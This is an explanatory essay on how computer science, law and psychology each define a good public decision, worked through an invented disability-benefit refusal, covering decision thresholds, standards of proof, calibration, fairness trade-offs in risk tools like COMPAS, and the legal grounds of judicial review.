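# What counts as a good decision: definitions in computer science, law and psychology

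## Why do three professions disagree about the same decision?

Courts and public agencies decide who is detained, who gets a benefit and who may stay in a country. Several professions study how well these decisions are made, but they don't share a definition of a good one. Computer scientists mostly mean a decision that keeps expected error or loss low. Lawyers mean one that an official had the power to make, reached fairly and justified with reasons. Psychologists ask whether the judgment behind it fits the facts, agrees with the person's other judgments, or came from a sound process. These differences caused little trouble until agencies began to build and buy computer systems that make such decisions or advise on them, which requires someone to write down what the system should aim for.

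In an invented case, a person applies to a public agency for a disability benefit, which the law grants to anyone who meets a certain test. Given the evidence in the file, the probability that the claimant meets the test is 40%. The agency refuses the claim without hearing the claimant.

A computer scientist would consider the other claims too. If the 40% estimate is sound, about forty in every hundred claimants with files like this one meet the test. An agency that refuses all hundred therefore wrongs forty people, and one that pays them all pays sixty by mistake. The computer scientist would ask how serious each kind of mistake is, then look for the choice with the lower expected loss (the harm from each possible error multiplied by its probability, and summed). The missing hearing matters to this calculation only if a hearing might have changed the 40%. Some computer scientists find this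 approach far too narrow. Narayanan (2025) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that an algorithm's statistical properties have at best a hazy relationship with what happens to people, and that assessing its harms requires looking at the organisation using it.

A lawyer would start by asking whether the claimant had a right to a hearing, then whether the official had the power to refuse, how sure the official had to be before paying, and what reasons the claimant got. If the agency skipped a legally required step, the refusal was generally unlawful, even if it later turns out that the claimant never qualified. Lawyers disagree about how far a machine can satisfy these demands. A post on the Oxford Law Blogs (2017) argues that officials can justify a measure by showing that it optimises a well-constructed objective function (the formula that defines a system's goal),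 and that disclosing the basic terms of that formula meets the usual standards for giving reasons. Mulligan and Bamberger are more wary. In *Procurement as Policy*, they describe government systems with an opaque logic that "bears no resemblance to the reasoning processes of agency personnel".

A psychologist would examine the 40% estimate and whoever produced it. The Practice's *Decision Science* (2022) summarises a review by the decision researchers Baruch Fischhoff and Stephen Broomell, who distinguish judgment, preference and choice. Judgment means predicting what will happen under each option, and researchers can check it for accuracy or consistency. Preference means weighing the possible outcomes, and for that the field has "no accuracy criterion". So a psychologist could check whether about four in ten of the claimants rated at 40% meet the test (correspondence), or whether an official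 who gives 40% to "meets the test" also gives 60% to "does not" (coherence). An official's estimates can be coherent but very inaccurate. But if the agency would rather refuse ten deserving claimants than pay one undeserving one, this kind of psychologist has no basis for calling that preference an error. A psychologist who studies procedural justice would instead ask whether the claimant felt fairly treated.

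The professions disagree partly because they evaluate different things. The computer scientist evaluates a policy for all the files that look alike, while the lawyer evaluates an official act towards one person. The psychologist evaluates a judgment, whether a person or a model made it. The refusal can therefore do well by one standard and badly by another without anyone having made a mistake. The disagreement is still about more than words, because the agency has one budget and has to choose, for instance, between paying for more hearings and paying for better forecasts.

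### What courts and agencies decide

When the agency refused the claim, it was adjudicating, which means deciding an individual case by applying general rules to its facts. Courts also adjudicate, but Zellick (2026), in *On judging*, a lawyer's reflections on judicial work, holds that judging differs from decision-making in every other sphere. It happens mostly in public, trained professionals argue each side, and the judge must give full and detailed reasons.

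An administrative decision may have none of those features. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines it, in short, as any decision that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. Its examples include decisions about benefit applications, entry to the country, drug approvals and whether to investigate a person's conduct. Many such decisions are made on paper, with no opposing side.

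Lawyers separate the merits of a case, meaning what the right result is, from whether an official reached the result lawfully. In the invented claim, the merits question is whether the claimant meets the test. A court conducting judicial review decides only whether the refusal was lawful, and usually doesn't decide the merits afresh. If it finds that the agency should have held a hearing, it will normally send the claim back, and the agency may hold the hearing and refuse again.

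Discretion is a legal power to choose among several permitted results. The official in the invented case has no discretion over the benefit, because the law grants it to anyone who meets the test, but may well have some over whether to order another medical report. A judge choosing a sentence within a range has much more. If the law allows only one result, an automated system's answer is right or wrong, at least in principle. But two officials with discretion can decide the same case differently and both stay within the law, so a record of one official's decision does not establish a single correct answer.

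### From a prediction to a decision

The 40% is a prediction, and an agency needs more than a prediction to decide to refuse. An agency that trusts the 40% completely could still refuse, pay, or look for more evidence. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) study systems that base decisions about people on predictions about them, and they list as one recurring shortcoming that good predictions may not lead to good decisions.

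Many of these systems are built with machine learning, in which a computer works out a rule from past examples. Their builders have to supply an objective, which is a quantity for the system to maximize or minimize, such as the number of wrong answers. They also need a label for each past example, the recorded answer used to train and score the system. A bank that wants to predict repayment can wait and see who repays, but no comparable event reveals whether a claimant met a legal test. The agency might use its own officials' past decisions as labels, or the results of appeals, or a fresh assessment by a panel of doctors. Depending on the choice, the 40% would be the probability that an official would have paid, that an appeal tribunal would have paid, or that the doctors would have found the claimant disabled. In the textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, Barocas,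 Hardt and Narayanan note that builders cannot avoid human judgment when they have no objective ground truth for their target.

The same chapter separates three kinds of automation that people tend to confuse. Programmers can translate an agency's existing rules into code, without any learning. A system can learn to copy officials' past informal judgments. Or it can search data for whatever predicts an outcome that policymakers care about, and base decisions on the prediction. Hand-coded rules have no mathematical objective, but whoever writes them must still settle every relevant criterion in advance. The chapter gives a real example from software that assessed ill people for a state-provided caregiver. One field asked about foot problems, and an assessor recorded none for one person because that person was an amputee. An official with some discretion could have noticed that the answer defeated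 the purpose of the question.

An automated decision system need not make the final decision. Under the Government of Canada's guide, the rules cover systems that assist or replace human judgment. They therefore apply to a program that scores a claimant or recommends refusal to an officer, but not to one that turns away everyone under 18 because the regulations plainly set that age. Automation is full when the system makes the decision about a client on its own, and partial when it contributes information, an assessment or one step in a series. Coglianese's *A Framework for Governmental Use of Machine Learning*, a report for a US federal body that advises agencies on procedure, uses slightly different categories: the output can be one input among others for a human, a default that a human can override, or a final decision subject only to judicial review.

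The line between recommending a decision and making one is hard to draw in practice. In the Government of Canada's *DADM 3rd review Phase 1 consultation*, officials conceded that it was unclear and had caused confusion. The EU's Court of Justice faced the same difficulty in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay. A bank refused a loan to a woman with a bad score, and SCHUFA maintained that its business partners made the decisions. This mattered because EU data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. The court treated the score as a decision. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the court relied on a German court's factual finding that a low score led the bank to refuse "in almost all cases". By that reasoning, the same software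 could count as making decisions in one office and only recommending them in another, depending on how often people depart from its output.

The issue already arises with disability benefits. The US Department of Veterans Affairs uses AI on a backlog of 600,000 claims, and an official told Congress that a trained employee decides every claim. FedScoop's *VA's AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress* also reports Representative Nikki Budzinski's reply that the loss of 2,700 claims examiners since January 2025 had made it harder to keep a human involved.

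### Why a machine needs a stated target

People can run an institution for a long time without agreeing on its purpose. Before its 2025 amendments, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sought decisions that were more efficient, accurate, consistent and interpretable, made under Canadian law and in keeping with procedural fairness. Hardly anyone in the three professions would object to these aims, but the list includes no rule for trading one against another. An official can follow all of it in a general way without ever working out how much accuracy to give up in order to grant someone a hearing.

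Coglianese explains that a learning system cannot do the same because its objective must be defined mathematically. If the agency only wants accurate decisions about who is eligible for a benefit, the goal can be to reduce forecasting error. If it also wants to avoid unfairness to applicants from a racial minority, someone has to define fairness. It might mean benefits in proportion to each group's share of the population or of the applicants, or equal rates of wrongful refusal. Whichever definition they choose, they will almost certainly find that more fairness reduces accuracy, and they will need a number for how much of one to give up for the other. The statute may offer no guidance. Human systems get past such conflicts with what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls "incompletely theorized agreements", in which people agree on a word like "reasonable" without settling the theory behind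 it, but an algorithm's designers cannot do this.

Having to state the target may be a good thing. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* cites research by Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang on the rules US authorities use to allocate housing assistance. The authorities put veterans ahead of households with especially heavy rents, although helping those households seems closer to the policy's basic purpose, and their reasons are hard to recover afterwards. If they had been required to name a target for prediction, they would have had to argue about it openly. But that benefit depends on who names the target. Mulligan and Bamberger observe that governments mostly acquire these systems through procurement, which leaves the agency and the public with little say in the design, or even knowledge of it. A vendor's engineer may then choose what counts as a good benefit decision.

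An AI system needs a target, but the target can be implicit. Peluso Lopes (2025), in *Bias in Adjudication and the Promise of AI*, quotes a definition under which AI systems may work for "explicit or implicit objectives". A system that copies old decisions fits the implicit case, since nobody has written down what the officials were trying to achieve. An agency could also give the file to a general-purpose language model and instruct it, in plain words, to decide reasonably. Both approaches still involve a target. The copying system is built to agree with the old decisions, good or bad. The language model's developer trained it towards objectives that the agency did not choose, and the agency still needs a set of right answers to measure how well the model handles claims.

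### Can the definition wait?

*Defining Good Judging* (2010), a chapter in a collection on the psychology of judicial decision making, questions whether defining good judging is possible, necessary or even helpful. It does so while granting that scholars understandably want a definition before they study, evaluate or reform judging. Defining good judging first may delay the work and send it in the wrong direction, even though it seems the logical place to start. The chapter proposes starting right away on a painstaking, interdisciplinary inquiry into how best to structure the process by which judges decide, and reforming that process based on the findings.

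People can often recognise a bad decision without a theory of good ones. FedScoop reports that the inspector general at Veterans Affairs found 8,000 automated pension decisions or letters that omitted findings in the claimant's favour and summarised the evidence incompletely. A computer scientist, a lawyer and a psychologist would all call that a defect, and the department can start fixing it before they agree on what a good decision is. Institutions also discover some of their goals only after failing to meet them. Coglianese recalls that US regulators once set standards for medicine packaging that children could not open. Many adults could not easily open it either, so they left the containers open, and the regulators redefined their objective only after that.

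In *Evaluating Judges*, from the same collection, the law professor Gregory Mitchell takes the contrary view that any study of judicial competence starts by specifying a normative benchmark. Researchers then have to make the benchmark testable and interpret the gap between it and what judges do. Those who don't specify a benchmark tend to assume one anyway. Roach Anleu and Mack (2014), in *Judicial Performance and Experiences of Judicial Work*, find that programmes for evaluating judges usually imply a model of the proper judge, and McIntyre (2014), in *Evaluating Judicial Performance Evaluation*, complains that courts too often use such programmes uncritically. Rottman and Tyler (2014), in *Thinking about Judges and Judicial Performance*, find that nearly all official evaluations reflect how legal professionals think about judging, while the public cares most about how a judge reaches a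 decision.

The case for starting without a definition still holds fairly well for human judges. A judge whose court has never defined good judging still has training, colleagues, a sense of what would be outrageous and a higher court to correct mistakes, and can give weight to a consideration nobody had thought of before. An optimised system has much less to guide it. Training adjusts the system to improve some number, so somebody has to pick that number first. Builders can avoid weighing different errors by counting them all the same, but that is itself a definition of a good decision. It is also a contentious one, because it treats refusing a disabled person as no worse than paying someone who does not qualify. Under that definition, the system refuses the invented claim, because at 40% a refusal is more likely to be correct than a payment, and it refuses everyone else whose file yields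 the same figure.

An agency can keep part of the chapter's approach by starting with a rough objective and revising it. Coglianese suggests running an algorithm alongside human decision makers for a while to see how it works in practice. The agency will then have two sets of decisions on the same claims, and where they differ, it will need a reason to prefer one over the other.

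## What does a computer scientist mean by a good decision?

Computer scientists who work on decisions about people mostly start from the rule that one should estimate how likely each possible answer is to be right, then choose the one with the lowest expected loss. Elkan (2001) gives the standard statement in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* and points out that losses can be things other than money, such as wasted time or the severity of an illness. Under this rule, it is sometimes better to act on the less probable answer. A bank can sensibly block a large card payment that is probably legitimate, because it would lose far more from a fraud of that size than from annoying a customer.

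### From costs to a threshold

In the invented benefit claim, let p be the probability that the claimant is entitled, R the cost of a wrongful refusal and G the cost of a wrongful grant, both in the same unit. A refusal is a mistake only if the claimant is entitled, so its expected loss is p × R. A grant is a mistake only if the claimant is not entitled, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × G. Granting is the better choice when

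(1 − p) × G < p × R

Adding p × G to both sides gives G < p × (G + R), and so the agency should grant when

p > G / (G + R)

The right-hand side is the threshold. Suppose the agency thinks a wrongful refusal is three times as bad as a wrongful grant, so that R = 3 and G = 1. The threshold is then 0.25, and the agency should grant the 40% claim. Refusing it has an expected loss of 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, while granting it has an expected loss of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. Over a hundred such claims, refusing them all has an expected loss of 120 and granting them all has an expected loss of 60, even though granting them all produces more mistakes (60 instead of 40).

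The threshold depends only on the ratio of R to G. With R = 300 and G = 100 it is still 0.25. The agency therefore only has to decide how many wrongful grants it would accept to avoid one wrongful refusal, without putting a figure on what a disabled person suffers when it turns them away.

Correct decisions have consequences too, which makes R and G easy to get wrong. R has to measure how much worse a refusal is than a grant for someone who is entitled, and G how much worse a grant is than a refusal for someone who is not. Elkan shows what happens when costs are not all measured from the same baseline. The cost table for a well-known German credit dataset charges 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for turning away someone who would have repaid, and nothing for a correct decision. But a bank that turns a customer away has the same cash flow whether or not the customer would have repaid.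 Suppose it lends to one good customer and one bad one, and rejects one of each. It gains 1 on the good loan and loses 5 on the bad one, so it ends up 4 down, whereas four good loans would have put it 4 up. The difference is 8, but the table gives 6. The mistake happens not to change the threshold for a single loan, since either way the bank should refuse when the chance of default exceeds one in six, but the totals would mislead anyone who used them to compare two branches.

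The same arithmetic gives the value of the hearing that the agency skipped. If a hearing would settle whether the claimant qualifies, it would cut the expected loss from 0.6 to zero, so it is worth holding if it costs less than 0.6 times the loss from a wrongful grant. If it could only move the estimate to between 30% and 50%, it would be worth nothing, because the agency would pay in any case.

### Standards of proof as thresholds

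Legal probabilists, a group of legal theorists, think that courts already use thresholds like this one. In most civil cases the claimant must prove the case by a "preponderance of the evidence". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* explains that probabilists read this as a probability above 0.5, the threshold the formula gives when the two errors are equally bad. An agency that applied the civil standard would therefore refuse the 40% claim, just as a system that counts all errors alike would.

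Justice John Marshall Harlan wrote in *In re Winship* (1970), a US Supreme Court case about a boy accused of theft, that in a suit for money damages a mistaken verdict for one side is generally no more serious than a mistaken verdict for the other. This may not be true of disability claims. The two parties to a lawsuit can lose the same sum, but wrongly refusing a disability claim may take away someone's income, while wrongly granting one takes a small part of an agency's budget.

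Criminal courts require proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Harlan based that requirement on a shared judgment that convicting an innocent person is far worse than letting a guilty one go. The usual ratio comes from the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a court should convict when the probability of guilt exceeds 10/(10 + 1), or about 0.91. *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory* (Jellema, 2025) mentions that Voltaire preferred a ratio of two to one and Benjamin Franklin a hundred to one, which would put the threshold at 0.67 or 0.99. Pi, Parisi and Luppi (2020) find it curious that courts avoid defining reasonable doubt yet readily endorse precise ratios like these.

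The threshold of 0.91 comes from using Blackstone's ratio to treat a wrongful conviction as ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal. A court that uses it won't necessarily make ten wrongful acquittals for each wrongful conviction. *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (DeKay, 1996) shows that the threshold can lead to any ratio of errors, depending on how many defendants are guilty and how well juries tell the guilty from the innocent. If a thousand defendants each have a 95% probability of guilt, for example, the court convicts all of them, which produces about fifty wrongful convictions and no wrongful acquittals.

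The right costs are also harder to find than the formula suggests. Jellema uses an example from the legal scholar Erik Lillquist, who scores a wrongful conviction at −10, a wrongful acquittal at −1, a correct acquittal at 0 and a correct conviction at +1. A wrongful conviction is then 10 points worse than a correct acquittal, a wrongful acquittal is 2 points worse than a correct conviction, and the threshold drops to 10/12, or 83%. Other reasonable values for the correct outcomes, all consistent with Blackstone, put the threshold anywhere from 55% to 95%.

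People also disagree about how bad each kind of error is. In one study that Jellema cites, researchers asked former psychiatric patients and psychiatrists to compare restraining a patient needlessly with failing to restrain one who needed it. The median patient thought one needless restraint was as bad as 141 failures, while the median psychiatrist thought one failure was as bad as seven needless restraints. By the formula, the patients would allow restraint only above a 99% probability that it was necessary, and the psychiatrists would allow it above about 13%. Jellema concludes that there is no social consensus to measure, and proposes going back and forth between judgments of how bad the errors are and the threshold until both look reasonable. For an imaginary two-year preventive detention, initial judgments give a threshold of about 10%. That seems far too low, so Jellema revises the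 judgments until the threshold is near 50%. This is a sensible way to expose assumptions to criticism, but it lets intuitions about the threshold help set the judgments that were supposed to justify it.

Many legal theorists deny that a standard of proof is a probability. In one of their cases, a thousand people watch a rodeo and only 499 of them have paid. A spectator chosen at random is 50.1% likely to have got in without paying, yet it would be odd if the organisers could sue anyone in the stands and win on that figure alone. In another, 99 of the 100 prisoners in a yard kill a guard, and nobody can tell which one took no part. Each prisoner is 99% likely to be guilty, but most people still wouldn't convict. Treating the standard as a probability also causes difficulty when a claimant has to prove two independent facts. If each has a probability of 0.7, each meets the civil standard, but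 the probability that both are true is only 0.49.

Allen and Stein, in *Evidence, Probability, and the Burden of Proof*, conclude that courts should ask, and do, which side's story best explains the evidence. Cheng (2013), in *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof*, keeps the probabilities but replaces the fixed 0.5 threshold with a comparison between the claimant's account and its rivals. That helps with the two facts, since 0.49 is higher than the probability of each alternative (0.21, 0.21 and 0.09), although it is lower than their total of 0.51. Other probabilists reply that evidence as thin as that in the rodeo case should itself lower the probability. Lee-Stronach (2023), in *Just probabilities*, argues that standards of proof do reduce to probabilities, but that calculating them requires causal reasoning as well as statistics. Courts have sometimes accepted evidence that is almost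 entirely statistical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some US appellate courts have upheld convictions based on an uncorroborated DNA database match.

The objection matters for the benefit claim, because the 40% describes a group of similar files much as the 50.1% describes the rodeo crowd. It has less force when a court has to predict the future. Whether someone will reoffend is a matter of probability however the court approaches it, and Jellema thinks decision theory fits such questions better than it fits past crimes. A tribunal that looks for the most plausible story will also still make both kinds of harmful mistake, and people can still ask whether it makes too many of one kind. The formula therefore still seems useful for criticising a standard of proof, even if it fails as a complete account of what proof is.

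### Accuracy, ranking and calibration

Researchers often evaluate a system without saying how bad each kind of error is. The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of answers that are correct. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) call accuracy coarse and often misleading. If fewer than 5% of people arrested reoffend, a program that always predicts "will not reoffend" is more than 95% accurate, but it never identifies anyone who will.

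Worse, accuracy can rank such a program above a more useful one. Say that 50 of 1,000 people will reoffend. The program that flags nobody makes 50 mistakes, so its accuracy is 95%. A second program finds 40 of the 50 but also flags 100 people who would not have reoffended, so it makes 110 mistakes and its accuracy is only 89%. If a false alarm counts as a loss of 1 and a missed reoffender as a loss of 3, the first program's total loss is 150 and the second's is 130, so the second program is better despite being less accurate. If the two mistakes count equally, the first program is much better.

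Maximising accuracy is the same as minimising expected loss when all errors are equally bad. Elkan notes that standard learning methods aim to maximise accuracy and so use a probability threshold of 0.5 without anyone having chosen it. Scikit-learn, a popular machine learning library, has the same default, and its documentation page *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* warns that this is "most likely not optimal for the task at hand". An agency could leave the default in place and never discuss how much harm a wrongful refusal does.

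Researchers who don't want to commit to a threshold often report the area under the curve, or AUC. The curve plots the share of reoffenders a tool correctly flags against the share of other people it wrongly flags, as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. The AUC is the probability that the tool gave a randomly chosen reoffender a higher score than a randomly chosen person who didn't reoffend, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

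Dyevre and Shahvaroughi collect the figures for criminal justice. A systematic review of six tools used before trial found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. For nine tools used in sentencing, AUCs ranged from 0.42 to 0.82, or from 0.57 to 0.75 in studies of more than 500 people. An older analysis of 68 studies found average AUCs of 0.66 for offending in general, 0.72 for violent offending and 0.74 for sexual offending. So a typical tool orders a random pair correctly about seven times in ten, which is clearly better than chance but leaves many mistakes.

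The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If a faulty update halved every probability that the agency's system produced, the AUC would stay the same, but the 40% claim would drop to 20%, below the threshold of 0.25. To catch that fault, the agency would have to check calibration, the psychologist's test of whether events happen as often as predicted. The threshold formula only works if p is a real probability, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that very few studies of criminal risk tools report calibration.

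A tool can also lose its calibration when an agency moves it to a new office. Elkan gives a formula for correcting probabilities when the base rate (the share of cases in which the event occurs) changes. Suppose the 40% came from a system trained where half of all claimants were entitled, and the agency now uses it in a district where 30% are. If entitled claimants' files look the same in both places, and so do other claimants' files, the corrected probability is about 22%. This is below a threshold of 0.25, so the agency should now refuse the claim.

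Calibration isn't enough by itself. A system that gave every claimant the base rate would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help the agency tell one claim from another. A good tool needs to rank people well and be well calibrated, and the agency still has to choose the score at which it will act. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe this choice of threshold as normative rather than empirical. More data can make the 40% estimate more accurate but can't settle whether 40% is high enough to act on.

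### Equal error rates for different groups

Expected loss is a total across everyone, so it can be low even when one group of people bears most of the errors. Computer scientists have responded with measures of group fairness, which are often conditions on error rates. The best-known dispute concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have received a high-risk score. The tool's developer, Northpointe, answered that a high-risk score was equally reliable for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both could be right, and that no adjustment to the tool could satisfy both sides while the groups' recorded reoffending rates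 differed.

The proof needs four quantities for each group:

- p is now the base rate, the share of the group that reoffends.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people labelled high risk who do reoffend. Northpointe's defence was that this was equal.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool labels low risk.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool labels high risk. This was one of ProPublica's complaints.

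These are linked by arithmetic. Per member of the group, the tool correctly labels p × (1 − FNR) people as high risk. For each of them it wrongly labels (1 − PPV)/PPV others, because that is what the positive predictive value means. Dividing the wrong labels by the share of people who don't reoffend, 1 − p, gives the false positive rate:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Suppose PPV is 0.7 and FNR is 0.3 in both groups, and the base rate is 50% in group A and 30% in group B. For 1,000 people in each group, the numbers are as follows.

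| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffend and labelled high risk | 350 | 210 |
| Don't reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| Don't reoffend but labelled high risk | 150 | 90 |
| False positive rate | 30% | about 13% |

A high-risk label is right 70% of the time in both groups (a PPV of 0.7), but a person who would not have reoffended is more than twice as likely to get one in group A as in group B. To bring group A's false positive rate down to group B's while keeping PPV at 0.7, the tool would have to miss 70% of group A's reoffenders instead of 30%. Chouldechova considers a simple policy that gives people labelled high risk the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. If these are a year apart, group A's non-reoffenders would serve about two months more on average than group B's.

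In the Broward County data, the base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so some imbalance was unavoidable once the label was equally reliable for both groups. But these rates come from records, and the gap between them may partly reflect differences in policing.

Other definitions of fairness conflict in similar ways. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) cites proofs that any two of three popular criteria are incompatible when base rates differ: calibration within each group, equal error rates, and labelling the same share of each group as high risk. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an agency can get equal error rates by using a different threshold for each group, but then it treats two people with the same probability differently because of their group. The same work suggests choosing the measure to suit the decision. For detention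 it favours equal false positive rates, because a false positive means holding someone who would not have offended. For a screening test that only leads to a second look, equal false negative rates may matter more. Choosing a measure for each decision seems better than looking for one definition to fit every use, but according to *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025), the choice often falls to the designer of the algorithm.

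The incompatibility is also a matter of degree. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, study scores that are calibrated for the population as a whole. They take a weighted sum of how far a score departs from calibration within each group and how much the average score differs between groups among people with the same outcome. This sum always equals the score's mean squared error multiplied by a factor that reflects how differently the two outcomes are distributed between the groups. They call this product the total unfairness budget. For two groups of equal size with base rates of 50% and 30%, the factor is about 0.21, so a mean squared error of 0.2 gives a budget of about 0.042, and halving the error halves the budget.

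A fairness adjustment that leaves the error unchanged therefore only moves unfairness from one measure to another, while better predictions reduce the total. So Coglianese's warning that more fairness will almost certainly mean less accuracy is true of particular measures but not of the total. The result is limited in practice because unfairness in one direction can cancel unfairness in the other when the measures are added up, and the people treated unfairly in each direction would probably not see them as cancelling.

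### Scoring predictions or scoring decisions

Computer scientists disagree about whether their job ends with the prediction. Many evaluate only the scores. They reasonably argue that a developer rarely knows how serious errors will be for the people who use a tool, and that a well-calibrated probability is useful to both lenient and strict agencies. *From fair predictions to just decisions* (2022) argues that predictions should be as accurate as possible for everyone, with no systematic errors against anybody, and that moral argument belongs to the next step, where an institution decides whether to allocate by need, desert, equality or efficiency. An agency could then have a fair prediction and an unjust rule for using it, or the reverse. This separation is useful but can't be complete, because false positive rates depend on the threshold as well as the scores.

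Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, argue that researchers should evaluate a classifier by the real consequences of the decisions people make with it. They object that the usual measures already contain assumptions about how bad each kind of error is. Accuracy treats wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release as equally bad. The AUC is equivalent to averaging losses over many thresholds, with weights that depend on the model's own scores, so how bad it is to release a guilty person in effect depends on the model being evaluated. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common measure at the two conferences outside healthcare, appearing in more than half of the papers there.

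Flores and colleagues recommend the Brier score, which partly reconciles the two camps. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened. If a system gives a claimant a 40% chance of being entitled, it scores (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36 on that claim if the claimant is entitled and 0.4² = 0.16 if not. Lower scores are better. The Brier score measures decisions as well as predictions, because it also equals the expected loss averaged over every possible weighting of the two kinds of error, assuming the user always picks the right threshold for each weighting. Critics in medicine objected that this average includes weightings no doctor would accept, so Flores and colleagues propose a version restricted to a plausible range. An agency that thought a wrongful refusal was between two and four times as bad as a wrongful grant could score its system only on thresholds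 from 0.2 to 0.33.

Their argument is stronger when a tool's output goes straight into a decision. Jellema describes HART, a British police risk tool whose developers set it to treat underestimating a risk as a more serious error than overestimating it. Such tools often report a category like "high risk" instead of a probability. The developers have then done more than predict, because the label reflects their choice about which errors are worse, and a court reading it may assume a different balance of errors.

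Both camps rely on assumptions that courts and agencies often can't meet. Both need to know the correct label for each case. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that studies of reoffending usually count new arrests or convictions, although many crimes go unreported, and nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released. Anyone setting a threshold also needs to know how serious each kind of error is, or at least have an agreed range. Jellema reports that when researchers asked judges how probable future harm should be before they committed someone to hospital for a short time, the answers ranged from 1% to 56%.

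Finally, the threshold formula treats each case separately. That works for the disability benefit, which has no quota, but not for a fixed number of intensive care beds or an agency that can hold only 200 hearings a month. Flores and colleagues treat these as a different type of problem, in which the decision maker ranks the candidates and takes them from the top until the places run out. The effective threshold then depends on who else has applied. A claimant with a 40% chance of being entitled might get a hearing in a quiet month but not in a busy one, even though the evidence and the law are the same.

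## What does a lawyer mean by a good decision?

A lawyer who examines the refusal of the invented benefit claim starts with what the agency did, and may never ask whether the claimant is disabled. Courts in England, and in the many countries that adopted its common law, have gradually developed a list of conditions that an official decision must meet. Lawyers call failures to meet them the grounds of judicial review. The details vary between countries and legislatures can change most of them, but the core list is fairly stable. An agency that fails to meet one condition has usually acted unlawfully, however well it meets the others.

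### The conditions for a lawful refusal

An official needs the authority to decide. *Oh Lord, Please Don't Let Me Be Misunderstood* (Lawson, Ferguson and Montero, 2005) describes the "principle of legality", under which officials may take away a person's liberty or property only when the law authorises it. The law may also specify who decides. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a US Supreme Court case about ending disability benefits, Justice Lewis Powell describes state agencies that gave each file to a doctor and a trained evaluator. If the law governing the invented claim required such a pair to decide it, a refusal by a clerk alone would be unlawful, even if the doctor and evaluator would also have refused the claim.

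When a computer generates a letter, it may be unclear whether anyone has made a decision. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian court considered a computer-generated letter that appeared to cancel some of the interest a taxpayer owed. Two of the three judges held that the tax office had made no decision, because nobody there had gone through the mental process of reaching one.

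The claimant must also get a fair hearing, though this need not be a meeting. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court set a high standard for officials who want to cut off someone's welfare payments. By Powell's summary, they must give notice with reasons, let the person speak and confront hostile witnesses, and allow a lawyer. An impartial official must then decide on the law and the evidence from the hearing alone, and explain the result. For many other decisions, a letter and time to reply are enough. If the agency in the invented case never told the claimant what counted against the claim, it failed even that lighter standard. (In the US the constitutional right is firmest for people who already receive a benefit. The Supreme Court has never held that applicants have it too, although statutes often give them a hearing.)

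The decision maker must be unbiased, and must look unbiased to a fair-minded observer who knows the facts. In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), a village mayor who tried alcohol cases earned a fee for each conviction and nothing for an acquittal. The US Supreme Court overturned a conviction for that reason and held that the strength of the evidence made no difference. In computer science, bias usually means a systematic error in the results. An agency that paid its software supplier a share of every refused claim would face the same objection as in *Tumey*, even if the software's results were flawless.

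An official must consider everything that the statute makes relevant and ignore the rest. Judges don't always agree on what is relevant. In *Barry* (1997), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, let a council consider its own shortage of money when it assessed how much home help a disabled 79-year-old man needed. A year later, in *Tandy*, the same court refused to let a council cut a sick girl's home teaching to save money, because the budget was irrelevant to what education was suitable for her. The invented statute grants the benefit to anyone who meets the test, so the agency could hardly defend its refusal by pointing to its budget.

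This condition concerns what guided the official, so two officials can give the same answer and only one of them act lawfully. In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, Tasioulas distinguishes conforming to a rule, which requires only the right result, from complying with it, which requires being guided by it. A learning system uses whatever predicts the label. If postcodes help to predict who gets a benefit, the system will use them unless its builders leave them out, and using them may well make its answers more accurate. But an official who refused a claim because of the claimant's postcode would be acting unlawfully.

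An agency with legal discretion may adopt a policy, but it must be willing to consider exceptions. In *British Oxygen* (1971), a ministry refused investment grants for any item that cost less than £25, so a company that had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders, at about £20 each, got nothing for them. The House of Lords upheld the policy because the ministry had been willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. In the invented case, a program would break this requirement if it never ordered another medical report for estimates below 50% and allowed no exceptions.

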